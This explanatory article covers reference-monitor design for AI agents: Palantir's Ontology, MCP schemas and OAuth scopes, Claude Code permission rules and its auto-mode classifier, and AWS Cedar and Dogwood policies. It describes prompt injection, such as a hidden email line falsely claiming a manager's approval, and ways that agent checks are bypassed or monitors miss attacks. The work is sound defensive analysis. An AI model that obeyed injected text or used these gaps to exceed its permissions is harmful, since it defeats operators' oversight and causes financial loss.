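# Typed enterprise ontologies as a control layer for AI agents

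## Instructions, permissions and enterprise ontologies

An enterprise ontology is a machine-readable schema of an organisation's business. It lists the kinds of objects the organisation deals with (orders, patients, aircraft), the links between them and the actions that may change them. Companies first built such schemas so that separate databases could share one vocabulary. As AI agents have spread, vendors have also begun to offer these schemas as a control layer, which is software outside the model that checks an agent's request before it takes effect. How well an ontology controls an agent depends largely on where it sits in the system.

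### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own produces only text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function with no side effects that maps a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token. If asked to refund a customer, it can at best list the steps for someone else to carry out. An agent is a language model to which a developer has added a loop and tools, which are functions that other software runs on request. In each pass through the loop, the model outputs a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next step.

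The request is a tool call with a fixed form. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard to replace custom-built connections between models and data. Under MCP, a server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies which parameters exist, which are required and whether each is a number or a string. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters. *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers this exchange, requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but leaves the method to whoever writes the server. MCP therefore standardises how requests are sent, but the quality of the checks varies between servers.

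The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any email it opens as one run of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. The news site The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden words that tell a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. Developers have tried to detect such text, train models to rank instructions above data, and mark data as data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's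 *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency thinks prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy.

### What an enterprise ontology contains

*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) defines an ontology as a formal, machine-readable description of a domain, usually with one part for concepts and relations and another for concrete entities and facts. For a shop, the first part would hold an object type called Order, with properties such as price and date, and a link from Order to Customer. The second would hold order A-1042, a particular customer's purchase of a desk for $1,200.

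The US software company Palantir sells a product built around such a schema. In *The Ontology system*, Palantir gives the examples of an airline, which might model its flights, aircraft and crew manifests, and a hospital system, which might model its patients, nurse schedules and bed capacities. Palantir compares these objects to nouns and the actions on them to verbs. An action type is a named transaction with defined parameters, and it can have preconditions, which are tests that must pass before it runs. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) trace earlier enterprise ontologies from the Toronto Virtual Enterprise project of the 1990s to the Financial Industry Business Ontology, and note that their designers wanted to integrate data, not to constrain AI agents.

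Vendors claim that an agent which can act only through such a schema is limited and auditable in a way that written instructions cannot achieve. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* describes a design in which every action, by a person or an agent, depends on an authorisation grant that specifies the allowed operations. Tools can add further checks when they are used, and the platform logs what happens. In Palantir's worked example, about a fictional maker of medical equipment, an agent by default only stages a change for a human analyst to review, though the company may later let a well-tested agent finish the job alone. Much of the appeal is that the claimed limits on an agent's power do not depend on the model being obedient or wise, but the agent can still make bad decisions within its permissions.

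### A refund agent under two regimes

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails and may call IssueRefund(order, amount, reason). The shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500 and doesn't allow the total refunded on an order to exceed its price.

The quickest way to impose these rules is a prompt-level instruction, a rule that the model receives as text and that nothing outside the model enforces. The developer writes at the top of the model's input: "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Never refund more than the price of the order." Now the customer who bought the desk writes that it arrived damaged and asks for $900 back. A capable model will probably apply the rule and pass the request to a manager. But the email may also contain a sentence, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to the effect that a manager has already approved the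 refund. Or the conversation may have grown so long that the program has condensed it, and the rule has dropped out of the condensed version, a failure that Li and colleagues mention as well. In either case the model may produce this call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "IssueRefund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "A-1042",
      "amount": 900,
      "reason": "arrived damaged"
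    }
  }
}
```

The call passes a type check because the order number is a string and the amount is a number. If that is the only check, the shop pays $900. A schema could cap the amount at $500, but it would then block larger refunds that a manager has approved, and it still couldn't compare the amount with a price stored in a database.

The alternative is to write the rules as preconditions of the action type:

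```
IssueRefund(order, amount, reason)
  requires  order.refunded + amount <= order.price
  requires  amount <= 500, or a manager's approval on record
            for this order and this amount
  then      pay the amount, add it to order.refunded,
            write a log entry
```

The same email arrives, and its hidden sentence again misleads the model into producing the same call. This time the control layer looks up order A-1042. The first test passes, since 0 + 900 is less than 1,200. The second fails because 900 is more than 500 and the shop's records hold no approval, so no money is refunded. The control layer returns an error with the reason. The Model Context Protocol has a category for such business-rule errors, so that a model can correct its request. If a manager then approves the refund under her own login, the agent can repeat the call successfully. If the customer asks for another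 $400 the next week, the agent doesn't need a manager's approval, but the call still fails because 900 + 400 is more than the $1,200 the desk cost.

The check's security depends largely on where it gets its facts. It reads the price from the order and the approval from a record that only a manager can create. If the developer had given IssueRefund a fourth parameter, approved_by, for the model to fill in, the sentence in the email would work again, and the precondition would offer no more protection than an instruction in the prompt. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes the sound version as separation of privilege. It observes that when a system needs two keys, different people can hold them, so no single deception is enough to gain access.

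The preconditions cover only what the shop wrote down. They do not establish that the desk was damaged, and they would allow two refunds of $450 on the same day. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' tool calls, states this limit. Its monitor is meant to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately, but it cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy.

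### Three uses of an ontology

The shop could put its ontology to work in three places, and marketing material often runs them together.

The shop could put the ontology in the prompt. A program turns the definitions of Order, Refund and the two rules into sentences and adds them to the model's input. Tuan and Sanyal describe a commercial platform that does this, with a default budget of 2,000 tokens for the inserted text. The model may well use the shop's vocabulary more accurately, but the rules remain prompt-level instructions. Tuan and Sanyal say of their own platform that an agent can receive perfect context and still produce output that violates a constraint. Dattaraj Rao, an architect at Persistent Systems, is less careful. In a guest post for VentureBeat, he recommends that companies prompt AI to follow an ontology and says that agents built this way can stick to "guardrails". One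 of his examples is a rule that a loan stays pending until the bank has verified every document. An agent that has this rule only in its prompt can still change the loan's status if the loan system accepts the change.

The shop could instead generate tools from the ontology. A program would use the object type Order and its refund action to produce the IssueRefund tool, with its parameters and tests. Zhou and colleagues built a system like this for chemistry. It compiles ontologies into MCP tools that an agent uses to record the steps of a synthesis from published papers. When a record breaks a constraint, the tool returns an explanation and the agent tries again. The tests run outside the model, which is an advance on putting the rules in a prompt. But if the refund agent also has a password to the payment database, it can bypass the tool. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the generated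 tools the only way to create or modify a record, so every change has to go through the ontology's checks.

An ontology used as a gate defines a check that every change must pass, whichever tool it comes from. *SecureGARD* (2026), a research example, translates calls from different tools into a shared set of actions and checks each action against the current state before it runs. The translation matters because a company may have several tools that do the same thing under different names. If IssueRefund and CreditAccount both send money to a customer, a rule attached only to IssueRefund does not cover CreditAccount.

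Only a check outside the model can enforce a rule. Stating the rule in the model's instructions can make a prohibited call unlikely, which is enough for many purposes, but an external check determines what happens to the call once the model has produced it. Security researchers have largely settled on external checks. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies this approach to industrial maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence.

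### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a gate are older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to defend the machine against a malicious user who had every right to be logged in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements:

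- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If the programs it governs can alter it, its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

These three requirements are used to assess the systems in the following sections. Anderson showed how hard they are to meet with the example of a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

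Li and colleagues apply the same test to the defences of current agents, and rules in a system prompt fail all three parts. The model may not follow the rules, the text they are meant to control is in the same input and can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect well enough to verify. Software that intercepts tool calls can be tamper-proof and hard to bypass, but a second model used as the monitor still has to read text that the agent wrote.

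Anderson also considered a case close to the vendors' claim. He thought a secure query system could be built even on the insecure machines of 1972, provided that it checked every reference to the database and that users could only run queries, not write their own programs. He still worried about a trap door in the underlying software. An agent is in much the same position as those users as long as it is confined to typed actions and cannot open a command shell.

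For the refund agent, "always invoked" is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder call it complete mediation, which means the system must check every access to every object for authority, during recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. They add that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If a manager withdraws her approval at noon, a refund attempted at one o'clock should fail. The check must also be placed where it covers every action. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, and notes that a monitor at the level of tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares. If IssueRefund runs a script that also writes to the accounts, a monitor at that level would record the refund but miss the write.

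Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should work with the smallest set of privileges its job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The refund agent needs to read orders and call IssueRefund, but it does not need to edit an order's price. The shop's second rule depends on the agent not having that power. If the agent could raise the desk's price to $5,000, it could then pay out far more than the customer spent through a series of refunds below $500, and every call would pass the check.

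## How Palantir's Ontology checks an agent's action

Palantir's public documentation is detailed enough to follow one change by an agent from request to commit. It is good evidence of the checks Palantir intends to make, but it can't establish that those checks would withstand an attack or that customers configure them correctly.

The running example in Palantir's *Submission criteria* is an airline whose staff sometimes need to change the aircraft on a flight. The airline's ontology has the object types Flight and Aircraft, a link between them and an action type that replaces one aircraft with another. Only selected users, such as flight controllers, should be able to run the action, and the new aircraft must still be in operation. The airline writes both rules as submission criteria, which is Palantir's term for preconditions. In the notation of the refund example, and with an invented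 name, the action type looks like this:

```
ChangeAircraft(flight, aircraft)
  requires  the current user's groups include "Flight controllers"
  requires  aircraft.operating_status is "Yes"
  then      link the flight to the new aircraft
```

Suppose a mechanic grounds the aircraft due to fly to Denver, and an agent has the job of finding and assigning a replacement.

### The agent's scope and identity

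The agent can run outside Palantir's systems or inside them. Palantir's *Sample architecture* shows outside assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise, connecting through Ontology MCP, a server that offers parts of a customer's ontology as MCP tools. Palantir's *Pro-code agents* describes the inside version, a "pro-code agent", as custom code that a developer writes with an agent toolkit from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and publishes in Foundry, the data platform that includes the Ontology.

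Ontology MCP became generally available in June 2026, according to Palantir's *Announcements* (2026). It is safer to treat pro-code agents as a beta product, because Palantir's *Scoped permissions* and *Develop pro-code agents on a global branch* both carry beta notices, although its overview of these agents does not.

A developer who publishes a pro-code agent must choose the ontology it will read from and write to. Palantir's *Publish and call a pro-code agent* calls this the Ontology binding. It is only an outer limit, since an airline's ontology may well contain payroll records alongside flights. The finer limits come from the token that the agent's software presents with each request. Palantir's *Application restrictions* defines the scope of a token as an intersection:

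```
scope =  what the user may do in Foundry
       ∩ what the developer has allowed the application to do
       ∩ what operations the application asked for
```

If the airline's chief executive signs in to an application whose list contains only Flight, Aircraft and ChangeAircraft, the agent can't read the payroll, even though she can. Adding payroll to the list would not let the agent read it for a user who has no access to it. Palantir gives the example of a control-room display that never shows sensitive content, whoever has logged in.

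The second term provides most of the restriction, because the third is easy to leave open. A restricted application that requests no particular operations gets every operation on its list. Applications are restricted by default, but a developer can make one unrestricted, which removes the second term. If an unrestricted application runs under a service account (a login that belongs to a program) and requests no particular operations, it gets every operation open to that account. Palantir advises customers to use unrestricted applications only with trusted code. Applications from before June 2025 also keep looser rules, including access to internal endpoints that Palantir does not document, until someone migrates them.

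The flight-controller rule tests the current user, so the result depends on whose login the agent uses. Every call through Ontology MCP runs under the permissions of the user who signed in. An automated pro-code agent runs as either the user who triggered the automation or the service account behind it. If a flight controller asks for a replacement aircraft and the agent runs under her login, it passes the group test because she is in the group. If the agent runs overnight under a service account, the airline has to add that account to the flight controllers' group or write a separate rule for it. The test then shows only that the request came from the right program, and anyone who can influence that program benefits from its membership. In answers to customers' questions, Palantir's *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* recommends user logins where per-user permissions and auditing matter, and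 a service identity with narrow permissions for unattended work.

### From tool call to submission

Ontology MCP turns each action type on the application's list into a separate tool, so the agent has no general tool for editing objects. To change the flight, it must call ChangeAircraft with a flight and an aircraft.

Developers can attach guidance to these tools. Palantir's *MCP tools and agent configuration* suggests telling an agent to look up an object's key before it calls an action that needs one. Its sample instructions for a to-do application tell the agent to search for an existing task before creating a new one, to avoid duplicates. Because these instructions are only part of the prompt, an agent that skips the search will create the duplicate unless something in the action type stops it.

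Parameters have types, so the second argument of ChangeAircraft has to refer to an Aircraft object. But the model doesn't have to supply every value that an action writes. Palantir's *Rules* lists the possible sources of a property's new value: a parameter, a property of an object passed as a parameter, a fixed value, or the current user or time. The submitter can't alter a fixed value or the current user and time. If the airline wants each flight to show who last changed its aircraft, it can take the name from the login, so text in an email can't make the agent enter a different name. That would solve the approved_by problem in the refund example if the action type's builder chooses this source. By default, Foundry creates a new parameter for each property that a builder adds to a rule, so whoever submits the action, including a model, sets the value.

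The Ontology next checks the submitter's permissions. According to Palantir's *Permissions*, the submitter must be able to view the object types and link types that the action edits, and their data sources, and must meet the submission criteria.

Each criterion compares two values, the first of which comes from either the current user or a parameter. The first airline rule tests whether the user's groups include one fixed group. The second reads the operating status stored on the aircraft passed as a parameter and compares it with "Yes". The agent can choose the aircraft but not its status. Foundry compares the values when the agent submits the action, so if the mechanic grounds the replacement as well while the agent is still working, the call should fail. According to comments in a Palantir software library, changes in the older Object Storage V1 may take some time to become visible, while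 changes in V2 are visible as soon as the action completes. A test run on V1 seconds after another action had grounded the aircraft could presumably still find the old status.

Builders can nest conditions and require all, any or none of them to hold. If a condition depends on a user attribute that the submitter can't access, the condition fails, which is the safe outcome. However, criteria can't test attachments or parameters that hold a set of objects. A rule that no aircraft may have overlapping flights is also hard to express as criteria because it concerns flights that aren't among the parameters, so the airline would probably need to write that test as code. Criteria belong to a single action type, so if the airline has another action that reassigns aircraft on many flights at once, it must add both rules there too.

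When a criterion fails, Foundry returns a message that the builder wrote. Developers can still misread the response, because HTTP 200, the usual success code, means only that the server received and processed the request. The validation result in the response body shows whether the action took effect. Software that ignores this result could report to the agent that the flight has a new aircraft when nothing has changed. Developers can also test a call in advance, but for performance reasons the test described in Palantir's *validate action* does not check existing data, such as whether another object already uses a key, so a call that passes may still fail.

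The airline may also want a person to approve the change. According to Palantir's documentation of agent tools, chatbot developers can let an action run automatically or only after the user confirms it. They set this on the agent's tool rather than on the action type, so one agent may need confirmation before it changes an aircraft while another does not. For agents that write a lot of data, answers on Palantir's forum suggest a stricter division of labour, in which the agent returns a typed proposal, ordinary code applies it, and a person or a validator checks the outcome.

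### The transaction and its side effects

According to Palantir's *Action types*, an action can change several objects in a single transaction. The airline's ChangeAircraft action modifies only one property of one object. A flight has one aircraft but an aircraft can have many flights, so builders change the link between them by editing the flight property that holds the aircraft's key. When an action has several rules, Foundry compiles them into a single edit per object. If one rule sets a property to A and a later one sets it to B, the edit contains only B.

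A builder can replace these rules with a function, which is code that computes the edits. Foundry then allows no other rule in the action type, since code can do everything the rules can. The submission criteria still apply, but anyone who wants to know what the action can change has to read the code.

Actions can also have effects outside the ontology, such as a notification or a request to another company system. Foundry triggers no side effects if the submission criteria fail. If they pass, the order of events matters. Suppose the airline's crew-scheduling system is separate software that has to learn about the new aircraft. Palantir's *Webhooks* offers two ways to send the request:

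- A writeback request goes out before Foundry changes anything. If the request fails, the flight keeps its old aircraft. But the scheduling system may accept the change and the ontology edit may then fail, which leaves the two systems in disagreement.
- A side-effect request goes out after the edit. The user may already have seen a success message by then, and Foundry does not show her if the request fails. One action can send several such requests, in no particular order.

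The single transaction thus covers the ontology but not the systems connected to it. An airline that relies on notifications to a supervisor to catch bad changes will also probably miss some. Foundry sends notifications after the edit but generates their content from the data as it was before, so a message that includes the flight's current aircraft would name the grounded one. People who lack access to some of the data in a message do not receive the message, and the edit may succeed even if the notifications fail.

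### Edits that bypass the action

These checks protect the flight only if nobody can change it by another route. By default, new object types accept edits only through actions, and Palantir recommends this setting. Under it, the submitter needs only read access to the objects, so the submission criteria are the main control on who can edit them. If a builder forgets the flight-controller rule, everyone who can view the action type and the flight schedule can reassign aircraft, and so can agents that use their logins.

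A builder can loosen the setting so that the object type also accepts edits from Foundry's forms, its object browser and direct API calls. If the object type stores its edits in a dataset, submitters then need edit permission on that dataset. This permission lets them see everything in the dataset and change a flight's aircraft without running ChangeAircraft and its criteria. Palantir discourages the looser setting for new work. Switching back prevents further direct edits but does not remove earlier ones.

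An action type's configuration in Foundry does not show the permissions on the underlying object types, so the person who sets up the action has to make sure those permissions are right. Since June 2026, Palantir has let administrators test which properties of an object a given user can view, with some exceptions such as properties derived from other objects. Palantir's *Announcements* (2026) for July describes a panel that shows whether a chosen user can view an action type and meets its criteria, but someone still has to think of the right user and action to test.

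### Reading through SQL

The agent has to find a replacement before it can assign one. A builder defines each permitted write in advance, but the agent writes its own SQL queries to read data, using an Ontology MCP tool that covers all the object types on the application's list. Submission criteria govern actions, so they don't limit these queries. The limits are which object types the developer has exposed and what the user may view, including any policies on individual objects and properties. If the Aircraft type includes maintenance histories, the agent can read the history of every aircraft its user can view, though it needs only the operating status of a few. Developers can also offer query functions, which run fixed logic, but the agent can still query every exposed object type through the SQL tool.

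The results go to the model, which may belong to another company. Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* warns customers that using an outside model makes their data available to an external client, and leaves it to them to check that their policies allow this. Palantir's *Announcements* (2026) for October describes a further control, added that month to the company's AI platform. Administrators can set an allowlist of markings, which are labels that restrict access to sensitive data. The platform blocks a request to a model if the user's session has access to any mandatory marking that is not on the list, even if the request contains no such data. This rule is crude, but it avoids having to track which data ended up in a prompt. A user with broader access has to switch to a narrower session before using the model.

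### Who can change the rules

An agent that uses Ontology MCP can run actions but can't redefine them. Palantir's second server, Palantir MCP, is meant for developers and also became generally available in June 2026. It has more than 70 tools for building and modifying object types, link types and action types, but it can't write ontology data. An agent would therefore need Ontology MCP to assign an aircraft, and Palantir MCP to propose deleting the rule that the aircraft must be operational.

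An agent also couldn't delete the rule without a person's approval. According to Palantir's *Data governance*, every change an agent makes to an ontology through Palantir MCP must go through a proposal, which a human must approve before the change enters the main ontology. Agents can create new datasets but can't update or delete existing ones.

Palantir's *Branching the ontology* explains that proposed changes sit on a branch, a separate version of the ontology where developers can test them. Foundry checks whether the branch conflicts with the main version, and reviewers approve or reject the change to each object type or action type. The project's policy determines whose approval counts. People with approval rights can approve a change even if nobody asked them to review it. Others can record an opinion, but it doesn't affect the result. Staff who edit the ontology directly have to follow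 this procedure only if the airline has turned on protection for the object type or action type they are changing. An airline that wants a second person to review every change to ChangeAircraft, whether made by a human or an agent, therefore has to turn on protection for that action type.

The two servers separate using actions from proposing changes to their rules, but one agent can have access to both. The template for pro-code agents comes with Ontology MCP and Palantir MCP already configured. If a developer keeps both, the agent could propose loosening the rule on an action and later use that action, and the main obstacle would be a reviewer who understood what the change allowed. Palantir's *Build an agent with Continue* describes how a developer can also ask Continue, an AI coding assistant, to manage which ontology resources an agent can use. Adding an action type to those resources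 lets the agent do something new even if the ontology itself hasn't changed.

### The three reference-monitor requirements

Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that the programs it governs can't tamper with it. An agent that has only Ontology MCP appears to satisfy this, since Foundry evaluates the criteria and the agent has no tool for changing them. But the criteria depend on data that can change in other ways. If the aircraft's operating status reaches the ontology through a data pipeline, anyone who can edit the pipeline can make a grounded aircraft look operational. Palantir's *use cases* includes agents that modify pipeline code through Palantir MCP. In its example, an agent investigates a failed build, writes a fix, tests it and submits it for a developer to review. If that pipeline supplied the operating status, the airline's second rule would depend on the developer's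 review, perhaps without the developer knowing it.

The second requirement is that the system always invokes the check. The default setting nearly meets this requirement for users' and agents' edits to ontology data, but it doesn't extend to everything else an agent can do. In Palantir's sample architecture, an agent inside Foundry also connects to a server in another cloud and reads a database there, where the airline's submission criteria have no effect. An agent on a developer's laptop may also have a command shell and saved passwords. According to Palantir's forum answers, the local software becomes part of the governance boundary in this arrangement.

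An agent can also call another agent through Ontology MCP, which can offer a chatbot as a tool that looks like any other function. The chatbot may have actions of its own, and its reply need not mention what it changed. Those actions must still meet their own criteria, but a developer who checks only the calling agent's list of tools will not see the chatbot's actions.

The third requirement, that the monitor be small enough for complete analysis and testing, is the hardest to check from documentation. The airline's two conditions are short enough that a flight controller could read them and say whether they are right, which is an advantage over a page of instructions to a model. But the software that enforces them includes the login system, the token scopes, the data storage and the code that compiles rules into edits. The documentation describes how these parts should behave, and the customer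 has to trust that they do. If the airline has used a function to compute the edits, it also has to verify its own code.

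## Permission systems in other agent products

Palantir attaches its rules to action types, which can read the business objects they change. Most other agent products attach permissions to tools, and the software that checks a call often has little information about the business beyond what the call contains. For the shop, tool permissions can enforce most of the rule that a manager must approve refunds above $500, but they are poorly suited to the rule that the refunds on an order can't exceed its price.

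### MCP schemas and OAuth scopes

The schema of an MCP tool describes the shape of a call's arguments. Since July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) has let developers use any keyword of JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions, and some of these keywords express conditions. The shop could add this to the schema of IssueRefund:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 500 } } },
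"then": { "required": ["approval_id"] }
```

A $900 call without an approval number now fails, but one with an invented number still passes because the schema can only require that the field is present and has the right format. To check that a manager issued the number, the developer has to write server code that looks it up.

Authorization determines whose calls the server accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. For servers reached over HTTP, the specification builds on OAuth 2.1, a standard under which a user logs in and the agent's software receives a token to send with every request. Each token is valid for one server, which must reject tokens meant for any other. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead.

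The token carries OAuth scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read". If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The agent's software can then ask the user to grant it. A server may work out the required scopes from the call's arguments, so the shop could require a "refunds:large" scope for any refund above $500.

That is close to the approval rule but much broader. Once someone has granted "refunds:large", the token covers large refunds on every order until it expires, whereas the shop wants approval for one order and one amount. When the software requests a new scope, it also requests the ones it already had, so an agent's authority tends to grow over a long task. Whether a junior clerk could grant herself "refunds:large" depends on the authorization server, and the specification doesn't define how that server works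 internally.

### Allow, ask and deny rules in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files, runs shell commands and calls MCP tools, and its users control it with three lists of rules. If the shop ran its refund agent in Claude Code, its settings might contain:

```json
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["mcp__shop__GetOrder"],
  "ask":   ["mcp__shop__IssueRefund"],
  "deny":  ["mcp__shop__EditPrice"]
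}
```

The agent can look up orders freely, needs a person's approval for each refund, and can't edit prices. Claude Code applies these rules itself, so instructions to the model can't change them. It checks the deny, ask and allow lists in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code also removes that tool from the model's input.

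Permission rules can't enforce the $500 threshold. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule can match a parameter's exact value or a wildcard pattern, but it can't test whether an amount is over $500. The shop can have Claude Code ask about every refund, or it can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call. A hook can block the call, force a prompt or let the call proceed. It could also look up the order's price and the amount already refunded, but the shop would then have to build and maintain that precondition itself.

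Rules for shell commands are weaker because they match the text of a command. A rule that denies commands beginning with "git push" misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program. Similarly, a rule that blocks access to a password file stops Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands such as cat, but not a Python script that opens the file.

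Claude Code's sandbox closes much of this gap by having the operating system restrict shell commands and every program they start. The sandbox doesn't cover the built-in tool for reading files, so an administrator needs both controls. According to a University of Vermont guide, users can't override a deny rule their administrator has set, but they can widen what the sandbox lets them read.

Whoever controls the machine can also weaken the permission rules. In Claude Code, an extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block, if the machine has no administrator settings and no business login. By Anderson's standard, the rules are tamper-proof only if neither the agent nor any code it installs can alter or override them.

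### Approval as a safeguard

An ask rule depends on the person who answers the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

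The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than engineers working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. But habit explains more easily than low stakes why people became worse at spotting danger as they saw more prompts.

The change was to "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had caught, so using both would still have let 110 through. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Any "ask" rules that a user has written still trigger a prompt.

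A classifier is a better reviewer than a tired person, but it is still a model judging text, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks built to find its failures. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

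Many Claude Code users had already stopped reading permission prompts. As of June 2026, 62% had used the mode that bypasses prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

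Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Plans come up less often and describe a whole piece of work, which probably makes them easier to judge. This is a reason for the shop to require approval only for refunds above a threshold. A manager who sees a few refunds above $500 each day, with the order and the reason attached, is more likely to notice a bad one than a clerk who has to confirm every refund. Similarly, the analyst who reviews staged changes in Palantir's worked example is more likely to miss a bad one if the agent stages hundreds of them.

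### Policies at a gateway

A gateway is a server between agents and their tools that checks every call passing through it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells one as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AgentCore's policy feature became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that companies should treat the model as an untrusted actor. It says that checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts but become hard to audit when a company has many tools.

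The gateway refuses every call unless a policy permits it. Customers can write policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS in which a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. With the gateway's long identifier shortened, the basic $500 limit looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___IssueRefund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
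)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The rule is short enough for a shop manager to read, but she has to read it closely. If IssueRefund counts in cents, a limit of 500 means $5. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the code tests for less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

AWS generates the vocabulary for these Cedar policies from the gateway's list of MCP tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and each parameter gets a type. The vocabulary has no Order or Customer type, and a policy can't define one. A policy can read only the call's arguments, the time, and facts about the user from the login, such as a name or role.

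The model can't alter the facts from the login, but it does supply the arguments, which creates the same problem as approved_by. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the call. If a customer misleads the agent about the date, the policy could allow a refund on an older order, unless the refund tool checks the date again.

#### Adding the manager's approval

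Cedar judges each call on its own, so it can't tell whether a manager has approved a refund. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes almost exactly the shop's rule. Adapted to the shop, and with an invented tool that asks a manager for approval, it reads:

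```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___IssueRefund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"Shop___RequestApproval"::response{
      eventResource:   resource,
      input.order:     context.input.order,
      input.amount:    context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
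    }
};
```

The gateway now blocks a refund above $500 unless RequestApproval returned an approval for the same order and amount within the last 30 minutes. The shop also needs permit rules for both tools, without the earlier rule's $500 limit. The approval comes from the approval tool, so a sentence hidden in an email can't supply it. AWS's own version checks that the charge matches, but not the amount, so a supervisor's approval of a $600 refund would also allow a larger one on the same charge.

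An approval under this rule also works more than once. If a manager approves the $900 refund for the desk and the agent sends the call twice within half an hour, the gateway permits both, and the shop refunds $1,800 on a $1,200 desk. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a pattern that limits an approval to one use by requiring that no such payment has completed since the approval. But the gateway records a call shortly after it completes, so two refunds sent at the same moment might both pass.

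InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a similar mistake with a spending limit. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The two policies differ by a single word, and the mistake would never show up with an agent that makes one call at a time.

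#### The price rule

The price of the desk isn't in the call, so the gateway can't compare the refund with it. The shop could add the price as an argument and require it to match a price that GetOrder returned earlier in the session. AWS uses this technique to stop an agent from transferring money to an account number it has made up. The gateway could then compare the refund with a real price, though that price may have changed since the lookup.

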